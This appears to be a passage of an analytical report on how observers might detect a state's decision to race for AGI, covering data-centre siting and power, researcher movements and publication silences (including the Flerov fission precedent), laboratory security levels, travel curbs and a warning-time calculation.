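Documents sometimes help show what a data center is for. Huawei's material on Horinger describes servers designed for both training and running large models, and VNET has said that its campus handles training. Both descriptions would also fit a commercial developer. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in China's data centers had ties to the armed forces, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. An observer might expect a share of about a tenth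 in a country where so many large firms do some work for the military.

The location may also have an ordinary commercial explanation. Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* counted more than 30 data centers on a ten-minute drive in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. In satellite images this could look like a national project, but an Alibaba manager told Yicai that low electricity prices were the decisive reason for building there. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that demand rose so quickly in late 2023 that Alibaba's buildings in the city ran out of capacity, and that Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have built there too.

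A data center's size alone is no better a sign. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Companies competing for customers set those records. Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so China could build a site ten times larger and still only be catching up. Even a 1 GW site in China would have a commercial explanation, because VNET already plans three clusters of about that size by 2036.

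Electricity supply may be a weak sign in China because the government may not have to divert power from other users. By Epoch AI's comparison, 30 GW would be about 5 percent of American generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's. If China gathered 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly everything it had at the end of 2025, at sites as efficient as VNET's, the computers would need about 3.6 GW and the sites about 5 GW in all, or about 0.4 percent of the country's capacity. No province would have to close its factories to supply that much, although the demand might be noticeable in a single city.

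Spare power is harder to find in the United States, where developers can wait years for a grid connection. An order that moved one project ahead of the others, or cut supply to factories so that a data center could open sooner, would probably bring public complaints months before the building was ready. In China, the equivalent sign would be one site getting its substation while Alibaba and VNET waited for theirs. An observer could look for this by comparing dated images of neighboring campuses in Inner Mongolia.

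## Recruitment of researchers and publication silence

Outsiders can follow the careers and publications of the people who design and train AI models, even when a data center's owner keeps its tenants secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. A state that decided to race would need many of them, and would probably want to stop them from sharing their findings with foreigners.

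### Following people from job to job

Job notices can appear months before a new team starts work. They name the employer and city and describe the skills the employer lacks. An advertisement for engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one calculation is a better sign of a large training run than one for "AI researchers". But nearly all such notices come from companies with products to sell, and a secret project could recruit by private invitation or through a firm with an unremarkable name.

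Changes of employer show up later, in online profiles and in the affiliations printed on papers. In 2023 researchers at CSET tested how much an observer can learn from papers alone. They collected 850 papers by scientists in China on subjects they considered precursors to AGI, and identified about 1,760 authors and 370 Chinese institutions. Only 32 of the authors had written five or more of the papers, so a small team could keep track of the most prolific. Affiliations were less reliable, because they changed not only when people moved but also when an institution took a new name or a journal had different rules.

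Names also make researchers hard to track. Different Chinese characters often share a spelling in the Latin alphabet, and English-language journals often reduce a given name to an initial. The CSET team, despite decades of experience, could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to their Chinese names. Two well-known AI researchers are both called Yao Shunyu in English, though their Chinese names differ by one character. In 2025 one of them left OpenAI for Tencent, and the other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. An analyst who confused the two could be wrong about which company one of them had left or joined.

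Conference programs list speakers and authors, so they show who has stopped coming. An absence is most informative when a whole team stops attending while colleagues from the same university still do. A state can also forbid its researchers to travel, but it may do this only to stop foreign companies from recruiting them.

The most useful sign is several known experts moving to the same place. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of CSET's 1,760 authors changes jobs each year. That would be 176 moves a year, or about one arrival every two years at each of the 370 institutions. Ten arrivals at one institute in a year would stand out, although a rich new company could attract that many by paying well. An analyst would look at what the newcomers can do together and what they gave up to come. If they had left higher salaries at competing companies, and those companies had made no effort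 to keep them, a state order would be a plausible explanation.

### Returning from American companies

Tencent's Yao is one of the best-known recent returnees. He was born in 1998, studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, and worked on AI agents at OpenAI from 2024. He has been Tencent's chief AI scientist since December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*. *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026) reports that he works in Tencent's CEO/President Office and that he appeared in public on January 10, at the AGI-Next Summit. Anyone who had noticed his absence before then would have had an innocent explanation within weeks.

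At Tencent's annual showcase for its AI products in June 2026, Yao said that his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organization in China. CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that Tencent organized the event with local authorities and that a senior Beijing official opened it. In context, his goal still sounds more like a commercial plan than the start of a national project. He talked about untapped business worth trillions of dollars, and said that China's way forward was smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) describes his efforts to put AI agents into the company's messaging apps, WeChat and QQ. Tencent has strong commercial reasons to want this, and a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have given him a different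 job.

Other recruits went to Tencent's competitors. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in February 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, and Alibaba reportedly hired another DeepMind researcher, Hao Zhou, to work on its Qwen models. Three companies bidding for scarce researchers fits commercial competition. A state assembling a team would more likely assign all three researchers to the same project or make their employers share them.

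American policy can also lead more Chinese researchers to return to China. CNBC reports that uncertainty over US immigration policy has encouraged Chinese researchers to find work at home, sometimes for less money. If the United States responded by treating the remaining Chinese researchers as suspects, more of them might leave, and analysts might mistake these departures for the result of a Chinese recruitment drive.

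Zhu Songchun's career is much more closely connected to the state. Zhu ran a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years, until 2020. He now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was founded that year and received national status in 2022 as host of a state laboratory for general AI. He is also chief scientist of an institute that Peking University and the city of Wuhan jointly set up in late 2022, and that was advertising for staff by March 2023. The state did help a leading scientist pursue general AI, but it did so openly, and the CSET researchers found 39 papers from the Beijing institute. Like the official plans, this is better evidence that the state wants general AI than that it has decided to race for it.

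### The missing fission papers

The idea that scientists' silence can reveal a secret project comes from the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes how, in 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, after they removed the neutron source from a uranium experiment and their detector still registered fission.

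By then American physicists were beginning to keep their own results secret. *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a summary of an article in Physical Review Focus, explains that the Physical Review agreed to hold back reports of significant advances in fission research because Germany might use them. Glenn Seaborg's team in California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent the journal two letters about the work. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details did not appear until after the war.

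Most Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and the authorities sent Flerov to train as an air force engineer. He got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he urged other physicists to resume work on uranium, without success. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books, he then noticed that American journals no longer contained new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project.

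According to JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of American response to the Soviet discovery also helped convince the Soviets. The same account offers an innocent explanation: Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 gave Americans a good reason to ignore Soviet physicists.

In 1942 Flerov sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He received no reply, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Dyakov (2013), in a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked, says it is still unclear what happened to the originals of Flerov's letters to the government.

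Soviet spies had meanwhile learned a great deal. Except for the entry on Flerov, the table follows Zhang Guangxiang (2023), who studied how much spying contributed to the first Soviet bombs.

| Date | Information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 1941 | Agents report on Britain's uranium committee, its estimates of the critical mass of a bomb, and a decision to build a uranium plant | Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, shelves a proposal for a commission of scientists |
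| Late 1941 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy, warns that the United States has started a project | Beria takes the subject seriously and prepares a report in March 1942 |
| Spring 1942 | A captured German notebook contains calculations for an atomic bomb | Sergei Kaftanov, the defense committee's representative for science, informs Stalin |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin | A government commission recalls him from the army in June |

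Moscow's agents had described the British project at least six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, so his letter was not the first warning. The agents knew less about the American project. A letter from the head of state security, Merkulov (1944), dates the important agent reports on its beginnings to 1942 and 1943. The missing papers were American, so their absence was most useful as evidence about the project the agents had covered less.

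History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says Beria thought the early reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. The silence in American journals was harder to fake, because the British could have forged a committee report but could hardly have kept the research out of those journals. There is no sign that Beria reasoned this way, but an analyst with doubtful secret reports could do so today.

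Flerov's clue was also available to people without access to secrets. The intelligence services kept almost all their reports to themselves, and Zhang thinks this held back both Stalin and the physicists. In 1942 military intelligence asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences about foreign work on atomic energy. The Academy answered that it thought a military use during the war unlikely and that it had no information on the state of nuclear physics abroad, the same lack of information that Flerov had treated as a clue.

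It is uncertain how much Flerov's letters mattered. Dyakov reports that one of them reached Kaftanov, who had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered. Zhang writes that Kaftanov grew more concerned in the autumn of 1942 after a letter from a "G. N. Krylov", probably a mistake for G. N. Flerov. On September 28 Stalin approved an order that Kaftanov had helped to draft. In its published translation, the Wilson Center calls the order the official start of the Soviet atomic project. According to Zhang, Beria's report did not go to Stalin until October 6, so Kaftanov and perhaps Flerov could have influenced the decision. But Kaftanov also had the German notebook, and The New York Review of Books doubts that Flerov's letter would have been enough by itself. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists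 or spies deserve the credit, so both groups have had a motive to exaggerate their part.

The timing makes this precedent less encouraging. Dyakov dates the disappearance of open uranium papers to the middle of 1940, about two years before the Manhattan Project began. Scientists stopped publishing because they feared Germany, before the American government had decided to build a bomb at full speed. Flerov's conclusion was right in 1942, but a physicist who reached it in the fall of 1940 would have raised a false alarm.

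Flerov noticed the silence a little over three years before the first American test in July 1945. But the Soviet project moved slowly until the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin authorized a crash program.

### How long a silence has to last

Flerov relied on his knowledge of the field, but an analyst who watches hundreds of teams needs a rule for telling a real silence from an ordinary gap between papers.

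The analyst has to fix the list of authors before checking who has stopped publishing. Someone who starts with authors who have already stopped will always find a silence, because the list was selected for it. The analyst then estimates how many papers the group would normally publish. Its past output is a good start, but authors also retire, change fields and become managers, so the analyst should adjust the estimate using a similar group in another country.

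Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 researchers together publish two papers a month. On January 1 their government orders all of them to stop. Papers already with journals and conferences continue to appear for six months at the usual rate, so outsiders see no change until July. If papers normally appear independently of each other, the probability of seeing none in *m* months by chance is

e^(−2m), where e ≈ 2.718.

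The probability of a publication gap occurring by chance is 13.5 percent for one month, 1.8 percent for two and 0.25 percent for three. An analyst who wants this probability to be below 1 percent must therefore wait until the end of September, nine months after the order.

A partial silence takes much longer to detect. If the government recruits only the researchers who produce half of the group's papers, the group will still publish one a month instead of its usual two. The analyst then has to calculate the probability that the group would publish so few by chance. That probability is still slightly above 1 in 100 after 10 months and falls below it after 11.

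Watching more groups also makes the test slower, because it requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. With 100 groups and a threshold of 1 in 100, chance alone would produce about one false alarm each time the analyst ran the test. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 1 percent. The table gives the time from the order to the alarm, including the six months in which old papers are still coming out.

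| Invented case | One group, threshold 1 in 100 | 100 groups, threshold 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 9 months | 11 months |
| Half of the papers stop | 17 months | 30 months |

These times are probably too short. Papers bunch around conference deadlines, so gaps are more common than the formula implies, and an analyst who repeats the test every month has more chances of a false alarm. But many AI researchers put papers online before review, and counting these preprints could cut the initial delay from six months to a few weeks.

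The same test works for model releases, but there are fewer of them. If a company released models at random times, averaging one every four months, it would have to release nothing for 19 months before chance became an unlikely explanation. Most companies release models more regularly than that, so a gap of a year might already deserve attention, though a failed training run could also cause a gap that long.

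### Silence for commercial reasons

Passing the test only means that the fall in publications is real. American AI companies have a strong reason to publish less even if their government does nothing, because published methods help their competitors.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. If the same delay applied to the 30 researchers in the example, outsiders would see no papers for six months and then the usual two a month. The probability of that gap arising by chance is about 1 in 160,000, so the group would fail even the stricter test, although the cause would be a company policy.

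The companies also seem to have disclosed less about their models in 2025. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by academics, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new criteria and newly added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

American companies still publish a lot, but not necessarily what outside observers most want to know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the long safety report that Anthropic issued in April 2026 for its Claude Mythos Preview model, but notes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing power holds back frontier research. Counting documents would miss a shift from methods papers to safety reports.

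Chinese companies have become more open in some cases and less open in others. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, which let anyone download and run it, and described the training method in the journal Nature that September. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba continued to give away many of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it made the largest, Qwen3-Max, available only through its own services. Alibaba's choice doesn't need a political explanation, because a company can attract developers with free models and earn money from its best one.

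Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and is valued partly on the expectation that the state will support it. The company intends to keep releasing its weights, even though an observer might expect such a company to become secretive. If it stopped, that would be better evidence of a change in state policy than the same decision by Alibaba, because DeepSeek has less need to protect its sales. However, DeepSeek might also stop because it had decided to start making money.

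An analyst can identify some commercial silences by checking whether the company still sells anything. A firm that hides its methods normally wants customers to use the resulting model, and it advertises for staff. A laboratory that stopped publishing and released no products but still hired people would be much harder to explain as a business. It would also be suspicious if university scientists, who have no products to protect, stopped publishing on the same subjects at the same time as several competing firms.

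### Decoy papers and human sources

A government that knows about this sign can avoid producing it. The Flerov story is familiar in China, where the news site Huanqiu has told readers how a halt in journal papers revealed the American bomb project. The simplest precaution would be to let scientists keep publishing old results and minor findings, and to withhold only what matters.

Senior scientists would find it especially easy to hide a move to secret work by continuing to publish, because their names often appear on work done mainly by others. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, has more than 1,000 papers. If someone with a record like that joined a secret project full time, students and colleagues could keep publishing papers with that person's name on them for years. AI can also draft much of a routine paper, which makes this cover easier to maintain.

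During the Second World War, Germany was working on uranium and kept much of that work secret, but in September 1943 Moscow received issues of a German physics journal from the previous year with a whole series of articles on neutron research. Soviet scientists read the articles and concluded that Germany still had excellent physicists working in the field, whereas an observer looking only for silence would have missed the German project.

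To detect decoy papers, an analyst has to read publications as well as count them. A scientist who used to lead a field may be busy elsewhere if they now publish only small extensions of old work, no longer appear as first author, or no longer answer questions at conferences. But many successful scientists change in these ways as they grow older, and judging whether a paper is minor takes an expert.

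Monitoring researchers could reveal small experiments that are otherwise almost invisible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Testing such methods at full scale takes far more chips, but by then the researchers may have been at work for some time.

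According to the paper, whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering are the most effective ways to find a covert project. Intelligence agencies could look for salaries and chip rentals in financial records, or talk to researchers and people close to them. Governments could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist who exposed a secret state project would risk far more than a banker who reports misconduct, so the paper suggests offering asylum to the scientist's whole family.

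Much of this would require an agreement between the two countries. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and an AI treaty could include a similar right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects interviews to be effective. Without a treaty, Washington could hardly ask to interview Tencent's engineers, and would have to rely on spies, defectors and people who had changed jobs. The paper on research restrictions warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression.

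A treaty could itself create a false sign of a race. Under one of the paper's proposals, inspectors would review sensitive research before publication. Scientists would then publish less and later, which an analyst still using the old expected rate would see as silence.

All of these methods become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. The paper predicts that this will happen to a large extent within several years, and notes that a sufficiently capable system would leave computing power as the only essential input. A state would then need to recruit fewer experts, so fewer people could reveal the project. Human scientists might also publish less in every country because they were doing less of the work.

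## Security restrictions on laboratories, researchers and models

Foreign rivals can learn of a laboratory's discoveries from its papers, but their spies can also recruit its staff, break into its computers or tamper with its chips before delivery. A state that had put AGI ahead of its other goals would want to block all these routes. Many of the measures needed restrict where people can live, travel and work, and some of those people would probably talk about the restrictions.

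### Five levels of security

A laboratory has two main secrets to protect. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposed five levels of security for weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended them to insights. Each level corresponds to an attacker the laboratory should be able to stop.

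| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or a disloyal employee | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading intelligence service, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

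The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 cyber operations a year at $10 million apiece, but they reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets, which would very likely include a rival's AGI project. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives an unofficial estimate that most leading laboratories were just finishing security level 2 and moving into level 3.

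Insights are harder to protect than weights. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are also in notes, messages and researchers' heads, and a short conversation can give one away. They are valuable, too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A rival that stole a year of such progress would need only

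2^(−12/8) ≈ 0.35

times as much computing power as before, or about a third.

The experts at RAND's workshop worried most about spies who work through people. Security levels 1 and 2 require little more than good office habits, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds staff screening and bans personal devices from AI research. From level 4, staff must get approval for foreign travel, report personal relationships that could expose them to pressure, and submit papers and social media posts for review. Level 5 forbids remote work on the protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

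### What outsiders could notice

The times in the table are rough. They assume that a laboratory starts with ordinary corporate security.

| Measure | What outsiders might notice | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can use a model | Customers lose access | Hours to days |
| Travel approval | Speakers cancel, families complain | Days to weeks |
| Officials inside laboratories | New liaison posts, former intelligence officers on staff | Weeks to months |
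| Classified results | Fewer papers, vague job titles | Weeks for company rules, longer if staff need clearances |
| Government vetting | Job notices that require a clearance, foreign staff leaving | Months to years |
| Isolated networks | Chips no longer available to customers | Months at an existing site, years at a new one |
| Hardware checks | Unusual demands on suppliers | Years |
| Shielded compounds | Construction, guards, staff housing | Years |

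Vetting is slow because investigators have to read financial records and may interview an applicant's friends and relatives. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard American government check can take months or years. It also cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, so an American project might be unable to clear many of the people it most wanted. If several American laboratories moved their foreign staff off their most important work, some of those researchers would leave, and their new employers would learn why. Moving them would be better evidence of a race than hiring extra guards, because the laboratories would be giving up so much talent.

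*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft developed with leading laboratories, describes how to isolate a network. The network would have no internet connection. Within it, the computers holding the weights would sit in enclaves, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about three months to send out a one-terabyte file.

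Chips on such a network can't serve the public, so a company that isolated most of its chips would have to give up customers. Large data transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training a model across distant sites infeasible. A state can hide its chips from satellites by spreading them among many small buildings, but strict security pushes it toward one large site that satellites can find.

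Hardware checks would be much less visible. Chipmakers need years to add features such as memory that the rest of the server can't read, so a laboratory has to request them while engineers are still designing the chip. Few people outside the laboratory and the chipmaker would hear about the request. Level 4 for insights also calls for an independent check that nobody tampered with the hardware on its way to the laboratory, which a Chinese project using smuggled Nvidia chips could hardly pass.

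Laboratories may not be able to reach level 5 by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts or new legal powers. Either could bring government security officers into the laboratories. But a former intelligence official on a company's staff would be a weak sign, because people from intelligence agencies and AI companies already work together. The contributors to the draft include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

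Housing beside a data center would be easy to see from above, but construction crews also live at remote sites. Housing that was still occupied a year after construction ended would be more suspicious.

Leaks from a well-protected laboratory can mislead the people who receive them. For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly different versions of a training recipe in different groups, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. An analyst who obtained a leaked copy would have good evidence that the laboratory was guarding something, but might be wrong about how its model worked.

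### China's travel restrictions

China has tightened travel rules for its AI researchers in steps. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. By May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any foreign trip. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said a key goal was to prevent technology leaks. The government has not confirmed this, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions.

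The evidence about passports is weaker. Reports that DeepSeek was holding employees' passports appeared in 2025, but The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first controls there to 2026. It also says that top engineers at other private companies now have to hand over their passports. It credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's article mentions only state-owned enterprises holding passports.

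China also barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's agreement to buy the company for $2 billion. In April 2026 the authorities demanded that Meta undo the deal, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). They were apparently concerned about losing technology and talent. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel restrictions were not necessarily a response to this case.

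Chinese border rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they break rules on technology exports and endanger industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The rules' stated purpose is to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests. They also cover gambling and telephone scams, and the internet regulator has said they are not aimed at ordinary travelers.

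Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, summarizes the report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Officials considered these executives' work vital to national security. The rule was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted researchers. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time.

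### American limits on models

The US government has restricted models more than researchers. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

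The directive arrived on a Friday afternoon without specifying the national security concern, and the models were offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the government had not followed a transparent process set out in law. On June 14 a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

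This order resembled a rule for a secret project because it separated a laboratory's American employees from its foreign ones. But it applied to one company and lasted 18 days. A government that wanted to keep a model for its own AGI effort would have had little reason to let Anthropic start selling it again in July.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the government now effectively licenses models. The request fits the executive order's purpose of checking advanced models for national security risks before release. The evidence of a race would be stronger if officials kept several companies' best models off the market for many months while government researchers used them.

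### Other reasons for the same measures

Every measure in the table could have a cause other than a race. Companies vet their staff more carefully after a spy steals their secrets, and isolate their networks after hackers break in. Governments restrict exports during trade disputes, and firms try to keep their methods from competitors. To tell whether a race is the cause, an analyst can compare how many firms the measures cover, how quickly they are introduced and who coordinates them.

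A state racing for AGI would have reason to restrict several competing companies and the universities at about the same time, to use many measures at once, and to keep them in place even when the companies lost money. Other causes tend to produce narrower restrictions. After a theft or a cyberattack, the victim usually acts first and concentrates on the weakness the attacker used. Companies protecting commercial secrets act separately and keep selling their products. An export dispute tends to concern a named product or buyer, and it can end in a settlement.

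China's travel restrictions fit part of this description, because government agencies imposed them on several firms. But the restrictions were introduced over more than a year and cover the chip industry as well as AI. State firms, sensitive laboratories and some universities had been under similar restrictions for years, and only the extension to private companies is new.

Missing measures also matter, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define each level as a bundle, on the grounds that an attacker needs only one open route. Prior approval for foreign travel belongs to level 4, but DeepSeek still intends to release its weights, which can reveal some of the methods behind a model. A state trying to hide an AGI project at DeepSeek would probably stop those releases before restricting engineers' travel. The travel rules make more sense as a way to keep scarce people from taking jobs abroad,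 although Beijing could be hiding a separate project whose staff do not publish.

A government can also work openly on security for the whole industry. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces the draft to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A state preparing to race would need such standards, but so would one that only wanted to protect its companies from hackers. The draft offers recommendations and invites public comment, so it is very weak evidence of a race.

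### Secrecy against speed

Strict security protects a project but also slows it down. Researchers need to combine ideas from different fields, but at level 5 those in the most sensitive groups can't work in any other group. They also can't work from home or travel freely, and some would quit. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth these drawbacks, though few denied that they were serious.

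Sella Nevo, who led RAND's first report, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that level 5 would apply only to the small groups that work directly with the weights of the most advanced models. A state that protected only its weights might therefore escape notice. But the 2026 report, which Nevo co-wrote, finds that protecting insights means restricting daily work much more broadly, so a state that also protected its insights would have to restrict far more people.

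A simple calculation illustrates the choice. Suppose that a project would take 18 months with light security and 24 months with strict security. Suppose also that a successful theft would save the rival 12 months, and that strict security cuts the chance of theft from 80 percent to 30 percent. On average, it then denies the rival

(0.8 − 0.3) × 12 = 6 months,

which is exactly what it costs the project. If the rival were already ahead and could save only four months by stealing, strict security would deny it two months and still cost six. With numbers like these, a state that was behind would do better to accept the leaks.

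The strictest security is therefore more likely in the country that is ahead. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so Beijing might reasonably race with weak security, and the absence of a clampdown there would be weak evidence that it was not racing. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a sudden clampdown would convince the rival that a race had begun and make it speed up. That risk gives even the leader a reason to keep its laboratories looking normal.

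### When a clampdown comes

Security can tighten before a state decides to race, as it did when physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. It can also tighten afterward. The secret town of Los Alamos, where scientists' families lived behind fences and the authorities monitored contact with outsiders, opened in 1943, about a year after the Manhattan Project began and about two years before the first atomic test.

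The slowest measures could give an observer the most notice. The task force behind the SL5 draft began work in March 2025 and wants laboratories to be capable of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans to complete the buildings, hardware and vetting programs in advance, so that a laboratory can switch to full security within six months of choosing to. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with a similar aim. Such preparations might be visible three or four years before AGI, but they are poor evidence of a race because they are meant to keep the option open for a government or company that hasn't decided.

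The final switch to full security would be a much stronger sign, because the laboratory would have to accept the slower work and lost customers. But it might come late. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of level 5 to be a laboratory close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If such systems led quickly to AGI, outsiders who noticed the switch might have a year or two of warning, or only months.

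A government that decided to race without these preparations could restrict travel and access to models within days, but it would have to wait months or years for secure buildings and cleared staff. Until then, many people without clearances would know about the project, and some of them would still be free to change jobs. Foreign intelligence services would probably have their best chance of learning about the project then.

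## Calculating how much warning the signs give

A simple subtraction gives W, the warning time that a sign provides:

W = D − (s + r)

The warning time a sign gives is D − (s + r). D is the time from the decision to race until the state has AGI, s is the time from the decision until the sign can first be seen, and r is the time observers then need to notice the sign, interpret it and convince the people who would have to act. Suppose that a state needs 36 months to reach AGI and starts clearing land for a data center after six months. If a rival government then takes 12 months to conclude that the state is racing, its warning time is 36 − (6 + 12) = 18 months.

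W is zero if the state reaches AGI on the day its rival is convinced, and negative if it gets there sooner. Either can happen even when analysts spot the sign promptly, because they may spend the remaining time arguing about it.

D is the least certain of the three terms. Builders' records show how long data centers take to build, and past intelligence cases give some idea of s and r, but nobody has built AGI yet. D also depends on how AGI is defined, on methods that nobody has discovered, and on how far a country's companies have got when its leaders decide to race. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from the heads of leading AI and chip companies, several of whom expected AGI between 2026 and 2030. Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave a range from 2028 to 2043. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes D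 by 15 years, far more than better satellites could cut from s.

### Three races, in months

The three cases below divide D into preparation, construction and development, which is the research and training done once the chips are running. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, though the construction times are close to those of real data centers. The low value of W combines a fast race with slow observers, and the high value combines a slow race with fast observers, so both are extremes.

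In the first case, the state needs new data centers. Preparation takes 3, 6 or 6 months, construction takes 12, 18 or 30, and development takes 6, 12 or 24. The first physical sign is land clearing, at the end of preparation. Observers then need 24, 12 or 6 months to be convinced that the state has decided to race.

In the second case, the state orders companies to give chips they already have to a single project. Moving the work takes 1, 3 or 6 months, and by the end customers have noticed that they are short of computing power. Development and r take as long as in the first case.

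The third case is a covert project with a tenth of the computing power. It spends 12 months collecting chips and fitting out a hidden site before outsiders can see any trace. Development takes 18, 48 or 120 months. The 120-month figure is 12 months of work at a tenth of the speed, and the shorter ones apply if the project can copy published or stolen methods. Observers need 48, 36 or 24 months, because they have little evidence besides missing chips and rumors.

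| Case | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers | 21 − (3 + 24) = −6 | 36 − (6 + 12) = 18 | 60 − (6 + 6) = 48 |
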